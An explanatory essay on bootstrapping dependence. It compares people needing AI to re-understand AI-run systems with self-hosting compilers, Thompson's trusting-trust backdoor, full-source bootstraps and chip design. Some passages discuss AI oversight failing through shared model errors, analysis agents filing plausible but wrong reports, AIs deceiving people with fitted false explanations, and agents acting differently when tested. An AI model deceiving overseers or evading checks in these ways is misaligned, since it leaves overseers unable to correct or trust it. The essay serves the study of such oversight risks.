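# Needing an AI system in order to understand it again

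## The argument that understanding AI-run systems would require AI

Bootstrapping dependence means needing a system, or one like it, to rebuild or re-understand that system. Engineers have dealt with it for decades in self-hosting compilers, which are written in the same language they translate into machine code. To build one, engineers first need a working compiler for that language. A similar problem could arise in organisations that hand their work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. If people in these organisations lose track of how they work, they may need AI to find out again, as investigators of OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

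Understanding a system here means knowing how it works well enough to predict its behavior, explain its failures and change it on purpose. Checking only means establishing that an output is correct, which people can often do without knowing why it is correct. For example, a shopper can add up a receipt and catch a wrong total without knowing how the till works. Many people also keep machines running that they could neither check nor explain.

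### The four premises

The argument runs like this:

1. People no longer understand an AI-run system well enough to change it.
2. The system is too large or too fast for people to study unaided in useful time.
3. The only adequate tools for studying it are the same AI systems, or ones that share their faults.
4. People who lack the understanding cannot check what those tools report.

Conclusion: people cannot regain the understanding they have lost.

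That is the strong version of the argument. In the weak version, people do regain an understanding of the system, but only as the AI presents it. They can answer questions about the system and may even change it successfully, but the AI chose which facts they learned and how to organize them. A case where people relearned a system with AI's help would refute the strong version, but is what proponents of the weak version expect.

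The strong version has a gap because premise 2 is about what people can understand in useful time, while the conclusion is about what they can ever understand. An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), paraphrasing the philosopher Paul Humphreys, describes this sort of ignorance as a practical limit, where people could follow the steps of the process but not soon enough for whoever has to decide. A ten-year study is useless to a minister with an election next spring, but people could still carry it out. The conclusion follows only if the system keeps changing faster than people can study it.

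The philosophers of science Boge and Paul Grünke call a process opaque if people do not know everything relevant about it, essentially opaque if they cannot know it all, and fundamentally opaque if no one can. Premise 1 requires only plain opacity, but the conclusion requires something close to fundamental opacity, so the other premises have to support the stronger claim.

### A benefits agency run by AI agents

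Suppose a national agency pays housing benefit to two million households, and AI agents do nearly all the work. They read claims, set amounts, answer appeals and rewrite the eligibility software whenever parliament changes the rules. After six years, the people who built the old software have retired. Then payments to separated parents drop by a tenth, and the minister wants to know why.

The agents write three million log entries a day. An official can read perhaps a thousand a day, so fifty officials would need sixty working days to read one day's log. The agency therefore uses analysis agents, AI agents that read a system's records and report to people what happened. These run on the same model as the agents they study. The true cause is that the model misreads a new clause on shared custody. The analysis agents misread it too, so they report that every decision followed the law and that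 many of the parents must have moved in with new partners. This is a shared error, a fault that comparing two tools does not reveal because both have it.

A loop exists when people need A to make, repair or explain B, and need B to do the same for A. The agency has three such loops.

- **Running.** The agents can start work only after a login service admits them, and the agents operate the login service. After a total power failure neither comes back by itself.
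- **Repairing.** Only the agents can edit the eligibility software, and since they misread the law, their patch will contain the same mistake.
- **Understanding.** Only AI can get through the logs in time, and the AI that the agency has is the AI it is asking about.

Understanding a system and being able to get it working again are separate abilities in practice. Technicians with a stored backup and a master password could restart the agency tomorrow without learning anything about the missing money. A lawyer who spots the misread clause understands the fault but cannot correct two million payments without the agents.

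People can break a loop in two ways. One is to start from a seed, a part small or simple enough to make or check by hand, and rebuild the rest from it. The agency's seed might be a short program that calculates a single tenant's basic entitlement. Staff would then add the remaining rules one at a time, testing each against the statute. The other way is to use an independent route, which reaches the same result without using the system. For example, two clerks could recompute a random sample of claims from the original documents.

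The sample does not need to be large. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) does the arithmetic for a different kind of inspection, in which auditors question AI researchers about their own projects, but it applies here too. If 5 per cent of cases are bad, a random sample of 90 has a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one. The clerks would need a sample of about 4,600 to have the same chance of including a fault that affects one claim per thousand. In both cases they learn that something is wrong before they learn why, though a wrong amount next to the clause that governs it is a good clue.

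The harm the loop does depends on what happens next. If nobody ever finds the misread clause, the loop has blocked recovery. If the clerks find it after two years of manual work, the loop has delayed recovery, and separated parents have received too little money in the meantime. The error could also go undetected, with the minister accepting the analysis agents' report and telling parliament that the agency has explained the drop while the underpayments continue. The strong version of the argument predicts blocked recovery, but premises 3 and 4 point more towards undetected error, because analysis agents will nearly always produce a report, and usually a plausible one.

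### Where the idea appears in print

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI seizing power. In its milder scenario for government, AI runs the administration efficiently and elections continue. The paper notes that citizens can question a human official, but AI decisions may be too complex for humans to review meaningfully. It adds, in half a sentence, that any review that does take place "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition".

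They do not build a full argument on that remark, but much of the material for one is elsewhere in their paper. In support of premise 1, they describe firms and workers who stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over, so the skill fades before the machines are ready. For premise 2, they expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. They also present a form of the weak version in a darker scenario about culture, where networks of AI systems largely mediate people's understanding of the world.

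*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) approaches the question from economics and national security. Under "Self-Reinforcing Dependence", it describes companies that adopt AI-managed operations and then need still more AI to keep up with the pace those operations set. It then describes "Irreversible Entanglement", in which nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, and people lose the skills to take command again. The paper compares this to power grids, which society cannot shut off without immense harm. The comparison supports only part of the argument. Engineers understand power grids quite well, so grids show that stopping a system can do too much harm, but not that a system can become too obscure to relearn. The harm from stopping still matters for premise 2, because an agency that cannot pause its agents has to study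 them while they keep running.

The most careful treatment is *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki from October 2026. They write that an organisation may keep its legal authority and its physical access to the machines but still find it hard to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. They therefore ask whether people can reverse delegation in practice, even if they have the formal right to. They do not think this difficulty is inevitable, since fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed handovers all make interruption easier.

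Two of their other points count against the strong version. Failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible, so a claim that the loss is permanent needs separate evidence. People can also often intervene before they have a full explanation. The minister in the example could restore last year's custody rules this afternoon if the agency kept a copy it can run.

Other work reaches a similar conclusion in different ways, such as the mathematical model of fading skill in *The enrichment paradox* (2026). *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted AI progress. If AI development stalled for a few years, an AI-run system would change more slowly while people studied it.

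### How well the premises hold up

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from the AI companies, and it is partly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who barely looks at raw code any more and sees colleagues depending on the models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff had "really no choice" but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another had produced. Roon said people were still reading the code about one generation of models earlier. If this account is accurate, it is a small real-world example of premises 1 to 3 together.

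Bodkin and colleagues also examined public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from the median regular contributor rose by 183 per cent. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 per cent on the rest. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes without detected AI use throughout, and a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as a reason to look closer, not as proof of lost understanding.

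There is some evidence against this argument. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that people who hand over a task may get better at supervising it. For example, an official who has never written eligibility software might know a lot about how the agents that write it go wrong. Practice or retraining may also restore a lapsed skill.

Three papers on shared errors are relevant to premise 3. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, so consulting all three gave a person little more information than consulting one. In earlier research on human crowds, forecasters' errors usually correlated at 0.1 to 0.3. Newer models may not help, because models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, according to *Great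 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found especially high overlap between models from the same developer.

So a second AI is a much weaker check than a second person, but it still has some value, because a correlation of 0.77 leaves disagreements to follow up. These studies support only half of premise 3. They show that AI tools share faults, but not that AI tools are the only adequate ones. The example of two clerks with a random sample suggests that other tools are adequate for some questions.

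Premise 1 supports premise 4, because people who give up a task can lose the ability to judge it as well as the ability to do it, a risk that *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises. Formal sign-off does not make up for this loss, because, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out, a person who understands nothing can satisfy a procedure that only requires them to approve or reject an AI's output. Yampolskiy also warned in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that an advanced AI could deceive people with false explanations fitted to the mental capacity of the particular people hearing them.

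But explanations have consequences that people can test. The analysis agents said that the separated parents had moved in with new partners. Someone at the agency can call fifty of the parents and ask, without understanding the eligibility software. This check meets the standard in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), where a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can see into the loop independently. Premise 4 is therefore too strong. It is more plausible where an explanation concerns things nobody outside the system can observe, or where the agents behave differently during a test. The extreme case is the superintelligent agent in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), whose reasoning people could not follow even with full access to it.

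### The reply that people have always studied tools with tools

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues that science should keep human understanding as an aim, and considers the objection that this kind of dependence is not new. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Science absorbed those losses, and according to the objection, there is no reason AI should be different.

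Philosophers have debated a version of this argument. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) starts from the common view that scientists who cannot check everything must trust one another, and that they can only trust someone accountable. With an opaque AI, there may be no accountable person who has the understanding they lack. Ortmann replies in *Of Opaque Oracles* that researchers can rely on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because it has proved reliable, without having to trust it. That seems right about reliance, but it addresses checking rather than understanding. A biologist with a correct protein shape may still not know why the protein folds that way.

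The four-colour theorem shows what the reply gets right. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. The computer checked more cases than any person could survey, so something like premise 2 was true, but premises 3 and 4 were false. Mathematicians came to accept the proof, and Heidari and Mohseni think this was partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both it and the program that checked the cases.

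Heidari and Mohseni think AI differs from earlier tools in two ways. When scientists stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, whereas AI can take over a task without any human understanding how it is done. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can do every step, including the checking. They conclude that confirming whether an AI is reliable requires a check that does not depend entirely on the systems being tested.

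The reply therefore does not refute premises 1 and 2, but it shows that they are harmless by themselves, because people have often used instruments to regain an understanding of something too big to study unaided. Nor does it refute premises 3 and 4 for AI, since the instruments in those cases either had a human maker who understood them or could be checked against an outside standard. AI-run systems will vary in whether they have anything similar. At the benefits agency, the clerks can compare the AI's answers with a statute in plain language and with what two million claimants tell them by telephone. If the agency's AI agents also drafted the rules, and settled claims with the agents of landlords and banks, the clerks would have far less to compare the answers with.

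## Compilers that are needed to compile themselves

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates source code into machine code, the long string of numbers that a processor runs, and saves it in a file called a binary. People who want to know what a program does read its source, much as the clerks at the benefits agency would read the statute, and hardly anyone reads binaries. So someone who reads the source and then runs the binary is relying on the compiler to have translated the source faithfully.

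Many compilers are self-hosting, meaning they are written in the language they compile. Suppose a team designs a new language called Plum. They write the first Plum compiler in an existing language, such as C. Then they write a better compiler in Plum and use the first one to translate it. They can now drop the C version, because each release of the Plum compiler can translate the source code of the next. The team can work in the language it prefers, and compiling its own large source code is a demanding test of the compiler. But fifteen years later, the C version may be lost or may not run on any current machine, and then the team can't build a Plum compiler from its source code without a working Plum compiler.

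### How a fault can survive outside the source code

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described what can go wrong in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He began with a harmless example. C programmers use short codes for characters that they cannot print, such as \n for a new line. Suppose someone wants to add \v for a vertical tab, which is number 11 in the standard character table. The existing compiler rejects \v, so the programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the new binary, which accepts \v. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the installed binary turns \v into 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler binary passes it on to the next one it compiles.

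Thompson then did the same with a deliberate fault. He altered the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that let him log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration that put both alterations into the new binary whenever the compiler compiled itself. He based it on an old programmers' puzzle, which is to write a program that prints a complete copy of itself. Such a program can also print anything else its author attaches. Once he had installed the altered binary, he could delete both alterations from the source. After that, anyone who recompiled the clean source with that binary got a compromised compiler.

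Users of such a compiler are harmed without noticing. Every rebuild appears to succeed, and reading the source more carefully does not help. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that faults below the compiler, in the processor's microcode, would be even harder to find.

Thompson tried this on colleagues. According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's online notes on the lecture, people in another department noticed that their compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. The extra byte came from a bug in Thompson's code. They rebuilt the compiler from assembly, a readable form of machine code, which happened to remove Thompson's code. In a 2021 remark preserved on *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson wrote that he was not sure they ever realised what had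 been going on.

Thompson got the idea from an Air Force study of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system. Wheeler credits the study to Paul Karger and Roger Schell. He also passes on a programmer's story about a former graduate student who had planted the same kind of fault in a compiler. The programmer spent 15 days tracing the problem to the compiler, then recompiled it from source, and the fault came back. This is only an anecdote, but the fault's return is what we would expect from Thompson's argument.

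### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

For years people assumed that nobody could reliably detect this attack. In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer posted a few sentences suggesting a way to do it, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed them into a full method with a formal proof. The method needs the suspect binary, the source code that supposedly produced it, and a second compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source, it has three steps:

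1. Compile the source with the second compiler. The result is a new version of the suspect compiler.
2. Use this new version to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result of step 2 with the suspect binary, bit for bit.

The result of step 1 will not match the suspect binary, because two compilers almost never translate a program into the same machine code. Wheeler uses a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 to explain why step 2 is different. Two C compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another binary. The new version from step 1 and an untampered suspect compiler have different machine code, but both follow the same source, so they should translate a given text into the same bytes. The suspect binary supposedly came from an earlier run of the same process, so if it matches the result of step 2, it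 corresponds to its source. The two will differ if the suspect binary contains something that is not in the source, such as Thompson's password.

This also works on loops with more than one compiler. Wheeler's example is a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java, each needed to rebuild the other. A third compiler from outside the loop is enough to check both.

The method assumes that the suspect compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and that the second compiler can translate the suspect compiler's source correctly. Most importantly, the second compiler must not contain the same hidden fault. It can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, as long as nothing in it interferes with this job. Wheeler suggests picking a compiler from an unrelated organisation, or one so old that its developers could not have planned for the compiler under test. The defender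 can also write a simple one and keep it secret. An attacker then has to corrupt two compilers in matching ways, without knowing which second compiler the defender will choose.

Shared errors are a familiar problem with this sort of comparison. Wheeler discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. AI models from different companies tend to do the same. Wheeler accepts that two compilers could mistranslate the source in the same way and that his method would then miss it. But he is looking for deliberate sabotage, and two compilers are very unlikely to contain the same elaborate, self-copying sabotage by accident. That seems right, but it limits how much we can learn from his method about the benefits agency. The agency's analysis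 agents shared an ordinary misreading of a difficult clause, and independent authors do tend to repeat that sort of error.

Wheeler tried the method on real compilers, and most of his trouble came from innocent differences.

| Compiler tested | Second compiler | First result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcc, a small C compiler | GCC | No match, because of a bug in tcc and two bytes it left unset | Identical after small patches |
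| Honest Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Match | Confirmed as honest |
| Deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | No match | The differences exposed code aimed at a login program |
| GCC 3.0.4, a large C compiler | Intel's icc | No match, because the build reused an old library | Identical after a corrected build |

The pair of Lisp compilers is the most direct test, since Wheeler knew in advance which one was corrupt. Both had passed the usual check, which requires a compiler to reproduce itself exactly from its own source. Only the test that used a separate compiler distinguished them. The match for GCC matters because GCC is an industrial compiler that much of the world's software relies on.

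However, Wheeler did not show that the copies of GCC people were using were clean. He first wanted to test the copy supplied with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how its developers built that copy for anyone to repeat the process. So he built and tested his own copy. He had to use an old release, since Intel's compiler could not easily handle several newer ones. Finding the cause of a mismatch also took a lot of work, because a mismatch shows that one of the assumptions has failed but not which one.

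People outside Wheeler's project have since used the method at least once, on GNU Mes, a small C compiler designed as a starting point for building others. They compiled it on three versions of Linux, using three major versions of GCC, and got identical results. Wheeler welcomes this but says it adds only limited confidence, since all three compilers were GCC and the three systems shared many components.

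A match also does not show that the source code is free of malicious code. Wheeler answers Thompson that everyone has to trust other people's work, and that the real problem was having no practical way to verify it. His method makes the source worth reading, because the reader knows that the binary corresponds to it. The method does not explain how GCC works, but programmers can learn that by studying the source of the program they run.

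### Rebuilding everything from 357 bytes

The other way out of the loop is to build a new compiler up from a small initial program instead of relying on an existing compiler. Developers of GNU Guix, a version of Linux whose users can build all their software from source, have gone furthest with this. Like other Linux systems, Guix used to start from ready-made binaries, including GCC. According to the Guix manual, these totaled about 250 MB and were "next to impossible" to inspect.

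In April 2023 the Guix project announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that it had reduced the starting point for more than 22,000 packages to a 357-byte program called hex0. It reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, ignores any comments, and writes each pair of digits as one byte. Its own source is such a file, with a comment beside each instruction. The digits in the source match the bytes of the binary in order, so a patient person can check one against the other. Similarly, people can trust a small proof checker because they can read all of it.

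Each program in the chain then builds a slightly more capable one:

- **hex0** turns pairs of digits into bytes.
- **hex1 and hex2** let the programmer label places in the code, so that nobody has to count bytes by hand.
- **M0** accepts short names for instructions in place of digits.
- **M2-Planet** compiles a simple subset of C.
- **GNU Mes** combines an interpreter for the language Scheme with a C compiler written in Scheme.
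- **TinyCC**, the small compiler that Wheeler tested as tcc, compiles most ordinary C.
- **GCC 2.95.3**, an old release, begins a series of further builds that leads to GCC 4.9.4.

*Thoughts on bootstrapping GHC* (Breitner, 2018) described Mes at a time when its Scheme interpreter was written in C and its C compiler was written in Scheme, and each could build the other. The developers broke this loop by keeping the interpreter to about 5,000 lines of simple C, which M2-Planet can compile. M2-Planet is itself built by the chain that starts with hex0.

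Some gaps remained in 2023. The first builds were still controlled by Guile, a 25 MiB ready-made binary more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. The chain also relied on the hardware and on an existing Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which the developers had not rebuilt from the seed. Wheeler thinks his kind of comparison could in principle be applied to chips too, but showing that two chips are identical is much harder than showing that two files are.

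The announcement says that developers had already put much of this idea into practice for the GNU tools in the early 1990s, but that "much of that practice was forgotten" by the time the Guix team tried to recreate it. The tools had also become harder to build from scratch. Since 2013, compiling GCC has required a C++ compiler, and since 2018, building the standard GNU library for C has required Python, whose main implementation is itself a C program. These changes presumably helped developers who already had working tools, but together they meant that the current releases could no longer be built directly from scratch, so Guix had to build old releases such as GCC 2.95.3 first.

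This worked because people had kept the old releases, but they did not cover every kind of machine. GCC 2.95.3 does not support RISC-V, a newer processor design, and the first GCC release to support it needed C++. Volunteers had to add RISC-V support to an older GCC that the chain could reach. The loop delayed recovery here, partly because people had lost knowledge.

### What the NixOS work added

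In a bachelor's thesis, *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, Jansen (2025) extended the approach to NixOS, a version of Linux built on similar principles. The process started from a seed small enough to check by hand and produced a working installation, including the Linux kernel. Three runs on a virtual machine with 12 processor cores took between 17 and 18 hours each, and the process also worked on an ordinary laptop.

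The hardest part to maintain was the supply of old source code. Some files had disappeared from their original web addresses. Others no longer matched their recorded checksums, the short codes that show whether a file has changed, probably because the sites that generated the files had updated their software. Jansen had to correct some checksums by hand and fetch other files from the NixOS project's store, and then made the process run offline from saved copies. Building from a seed of a few hundred bytes therefore also requires the source code for every later step, which someone has to archive.

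The chain did not cover the compiler for Rust, a popular newer language, which the installation still needed as a ready-made binary. Jansen also had to trust the firmware, the software built into the machine's hardware, and the computer that prepared the files. Like Wheeler's method, a clean chain does not protect against malicious source code. Jansen points to the attack on xz-utils, a widely used compression program, in which someone hid a back door in the public code. A developer found it by tracing the odd behavior of a login server, after nobody had caught it by reading the code.

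Few users will spend 17 hours installing an operating system. Jansen suggests that most of them could rely on reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same bytes. If several independent builders publish matching results, a user can download the binary with some confidence that none of them tampered with it. Earlier research found that between 69 and 91 per cent of the NixOS packages it examined could be built this way, depending on the release. But builders who all started from the same corrupt compiler could still publish matching results, so at least some of them have to start from the seed.

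The maintainers of Nixpkgs, the package collection behind NixOS, adopted a full-source bootstrap of their own around January 2026, according to replies in the forum thread *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*. On 28 January, in the developers' chat *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (NixOS, 2026), one participant listed what the developers still had to take as given: the hardware and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, some program to carry out the build instructions, and the seed. Another asked about Rust and Go and was told that both still started from binaries.

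Rust shows how a loop can get harder to break over time. A separate compiler called mrustc can build Rust from source, but only up to a version about 20 releases behind the current one. To reach the current version, someone would have to build every version in between, in order. New releases keep coming, and mrustc is mostly the work of one person. The strong version of the argument about AI similarly depends on a system changing faster than people can catch up with it. With Rust, though, the obstacle is mainly a shortage of labour, and more people working on mrustc could close the gap.

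By June 2026 the defence technology company Helsing had published *Trusting trust*, an audit of the seed. Helsing checked a 256-byte version of hex0 byte by byte, and all 121 checks passed. It then examined the next few programs in the chain, comparing each with two other written versions of the same program. The reviewers found no back doors but did find small flaws, such as early tools that do not check whether a file has opened properly. Helsing admits that its process still depends on an inherited compiler, which it used to compile Nix, the tool that builds NixOS packages and inside which it ran the chain. It plans to rebuild Nix with the new tools and compare the two versions.

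Helsing describes the seed as something "a human and their agent companion can fully read". Even if an AI agent helped with the audit, nobody would have to trust its report, because the seed is 256 bytes and a person can check all of it without help. A person could not check an AI's report on 250 MB of binaries in the same way.

Other starting points are possible. Wheeler's page lists a January 2026 work by Laurent Huberdeau, *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell*, which builds up from the standard Unix command language. If two chains with different starting points end in the same compiler, each is evidence that the other can be trusted.

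### Haskell, where nobody has completed the route

GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, is itself written in Haskell. According to its installation notes, users need to have GHC installed already in order to build it. As of late 2025, nobody knew of a way to build it from source code alone.

The Guix developer Ricardo Wurmus described the most promising attempt in *Bootstrapping Haskell* (2017). He started with Hugs, an old Haskell interpreter written in C. An interpreter runs source code without first turning it into a binary, so Hugs could in theory run GHC's source, and GHC could then compile itself. But some of GHC's source files depend on each other in circles, which Hugs cannot handle. Wurmus then tried to use Hugs to run nhc98, another old compiler, which works only on 32-bit machines. He got nhc98 to produce some output, but the programs it made crashed. In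 2023, nomeata tried to build nhc98 with modern tools from the C files supplied with it and got the same crashes, as described in *What's needed to bootstrap GHC with hugs?*.

Anyone with a C compiler can use those C files, but they don't solve the problem, because a Haskell compiler generated them and people can hardly read them. Wurmus considered relying on them almost as bad as relying on somebody else's binary. A seed should be something a person can check, and being text doesn't guarantee that.

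Breitner (2023), in *More thoughts on a bootstrappable GHC*, combined most of GHC's source into a single 680,000-line file and concluded that circular dependencies between files were probably the smallest problem for Hugs. Modern GHC uses many Haskell features that Hugs lacks, and some are hard to remove from the code. He estimated that anyone starting from Hugs would have to go back to a GHC release from around 2011 or earlier and work forward.

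Parts of that path already exist. Simon Tournier's comment on Breitner's post lists the versions that Guix could build from one another in April 2023. One chain ran from GHC 4.08.2 to 6.10.4, and another from 7.8.4 to the versions then in use. Nobody had yet packaged the releases needed to connect the two. The first chain also still depended on an earlier GHC, which had generated files needed to build 4.08.2.

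The best hope for that missing first step is now MicroHs, a small Haskell compiler by Lennart Augustsson, who released version 0.16 in June 2026 (Augustsson, 2026, *MicroHs*). It supports more of modern Haskell than Hugs does. According to its instructions, as reproduced by MyNixOS, it can be built with only a C compiler and a file that comes with it. That file is generated code, so it raises the same objection as the C files for nhc98. It would be cleaner to run MicroHs in Hugs, but the NixOS developers described this in January 2026 as barely possible. They did not know of anyone who had tried to build GHC with MicroHs.

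Wheeler's method is not an easy way out either, because it needs a second compiler that can compile GHC's source. In 2018, Breitner found that GHC was the only viable modern implementation of Haskell. The lack of a second compiler therefore blocks both ways out of the loop. There is no evidence that anyone has tampered with GHC, but its users have no independent way to rule it out.

Most Haskell programmers never notice the loop, because they can download a working copy of GHC in minutes and use it to compile the next version. For people who only want to write Haskell programs, the millions of working binaries in circulation are as good as a seed. The loop doesn't prevent GHC from supporting new kinds of computer either. The Debian Wiki's *Bootstrapping GHC for a new architecture* explains how to cross-compile GHC, which means running it on an existing machine to produce a binary for the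 new one. Even very old copies can still be useful, since GHC 4.08.2 runs on an emulated PC with a version of Debian from the same period.

Comparing existing GHC binaries does not help people check GHC, because the binaries all descend from earlier copies of GHC. If a common ancestor contained a fault like Thompson's, every descendant could contain it too, and the comparison would not reveal it.

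The loop would disrupt daily use only if all the working copies disappeared. Even then, it would probably delay recovery rather than prevent it. GHC's source code is public and programmers understand it, so a team could write a new compiler in C for as much of Haskell as an early GHC needs, then work up through the later releases. That could take years, whereas downloading a working copy takes minutes, which helps explain why nobody has done it.

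## Chips that are needed to make chips

The compiler developers all had to take the computer they worked on as given. Chips depend on earlier chips much as compilers depend on earlier compilers, but chips are harder to replace. Anyone can copy a compiler in minutes, while making a chip takes a factory whose machines also contain chips.

### One phone processor

Apple's A17 Pro, used in some of its 2023 phones, has 19 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, on a piece of silicon about a centimetre across. Engineers use a language such as Verilog to describe what a chip should do, and design software turns the description into a layout, a file that records every shape on every layer. Much of a layout consists of standard cells, which van Driel and Post describe in *Reverse engineering an ASIC* as ready-made components, such as logic gates, that designers can use without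 drawing each one from transistors. The software places the cells, wires them together and checks that signals will arrive in time. A person could check any single connection, but looking at every transistor in an A17 Pro for one second each would take about 600 years without sleep.

The factory then prints the layout onto silicon with light, one layer at a time. For the finest layers it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. To produce the light, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. The machine must also align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. Computers control both the laser and the alignment, because people aren't fast or steady enough to do it by hand.

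Silicon goes through the factory as wafers, discs the size of a dinner plate that each carry hundreds of chips. Inspection machines scan the wafers for defects too small to see, and computers compare the images. Other computers track each wafer through more than a thousand steps over several months and adjust the equipment as it drifts.

People understand what the earlier chips do at each of these stages, even though they could not do it themselves, but no one person understands all of it. ASML's *Meeting the challenge of the global chip shortage through collaboration* describes an industry in which academics, suppliers and customers in different countries have depended on each other for decades.

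### Drawing a processor by hand

The industry entered this loop gradually, starting with chips that people could design on paper. One was the Intel 4004 of 1971, the first commercial microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip. *History of 4004*, by the chip's designers Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, describes how they made it.

Intel had agreed to produce a set of chips for Busicom, a Japanese calculator company. Busicom's engineer Masatoshi Shima worked out the processor's detailed logic in June and July 1970. Federico Faggin of Intel designed most of the circuits with a slide rule and graphs of how real transistors behaved. Intel had access to a mainframe computer through a teletype that printed ten characters a second, but it discouraged Faggin from using the mainframe because of the cost.

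Three draftsmen drew the layout in coloured pencil at 500 times its real size, so a chip of 3 by 4 mm became a drawing of 1.5 by 2 metres. Staff placed the drawing under rubylith, a plastic sheet with a thin red coating, and cut and peeled away the coating to match. They made six sheets, one for each layer. Intel photographed the sheets at smaller and smaller sizes to make the masks, the stencils through which light shines onto the wafer.

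People also checked the work by eye. Shima helped check the logic, the layout and the rubylith, according to EEJournal. The Chip Letter's *Robert Noyce And The Road To El Dorado* recounts that Robert Noyce, one of Intel's founders, would come into the layout room and join him.

The first 4004 wafers arrived at the end of December 1970, and none of the chips worked. Within half an hour Faggin found that the factory had left out one of the layers. He could do this because he understood the whole chip, including what each layer was for. A new batch in January worked, apart from two minor bugs, and by March 1971 Intel had fully working chips.

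This way of working could not last, because the number of transistors grew so fast.

| Year | Processor | Transistors | Compared with the 4004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 1 |
| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 29,000 | 13 times |
| 1985 | Intel 386 | 275,000 | 120 times |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 3.1 million | 1,300 times |
| 2023 | Apple A17 Pro | 19 billion | 8 million times |

Laying out chips by hand was still common in the 1970s. The Computer History Museum's *Designing Integrated Circuits* shows a hand-cut rubylith layer for a memory chip that stored 4,096 bits. Layout staff also drew most of the 8086 by hand. Intel used software to place and connect part of the 386's logic. By the time of the Pentium, drawing and checking a whole processor on paper had become impractical. A drawing of the A17 Pro with lines as thick as those on the 4004 drawing would be more than 3 km wide.

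The design software ran on chips from earlier generations. In the early 1980s, engineers used workstations built around the Motorola 68000, a processor with about 68,000 transistors, to design chips several times as complex. Even the 4004 depended slightly on earlier electronics, which were in Intel's mainframe, though the 4004's designers made little use of that computer.

Software that checks chip designs can miss errors. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium, which had been on sale for more than a year, got some divisions slightly wrong because entries were missing from a table built into the chip. He noticed because his Pentium gave different results from his older computers, whose earlier generation of chips provided an independent way to get the right answer.

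### The shortage of 2021 and 2022

The nearest thing to a test of this loop came during the pandemic, when demand for chips exceeded supply. Chipmakers ordered more equipment to increase production, but the equipment makers were also short of parts.

In March 2022 ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, predicted a two-year shortage of critical chip-making equipment, according to DutchNews' *ASML says chip makers face a two year shortage of key machinery* (2022). A month later he said that customers were waiting more than a year for ASML's most advanced machines. Almost every customer ASML had ever sold a machine to was also looking for older equipment, according to Yole Group's *ASML boss says zero signs of easing demand from semiconductor manufacturers*. Wennink estimated that ASML could meet at most about 60 per cent of demand for advanced lithography machines. TechSpot reported that delivery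 times for chip-making tools had passed 18 months.

Lam Research, an American equipment maker, was struggling to get enough components to fill its orders. Its chief executive, Tim Archer, warned that supply delays could limit how much the industry invested in equipment that year, as quoted in SupplyChainBrain's *Chip starved firms are scavenging silicon from washing machines*.

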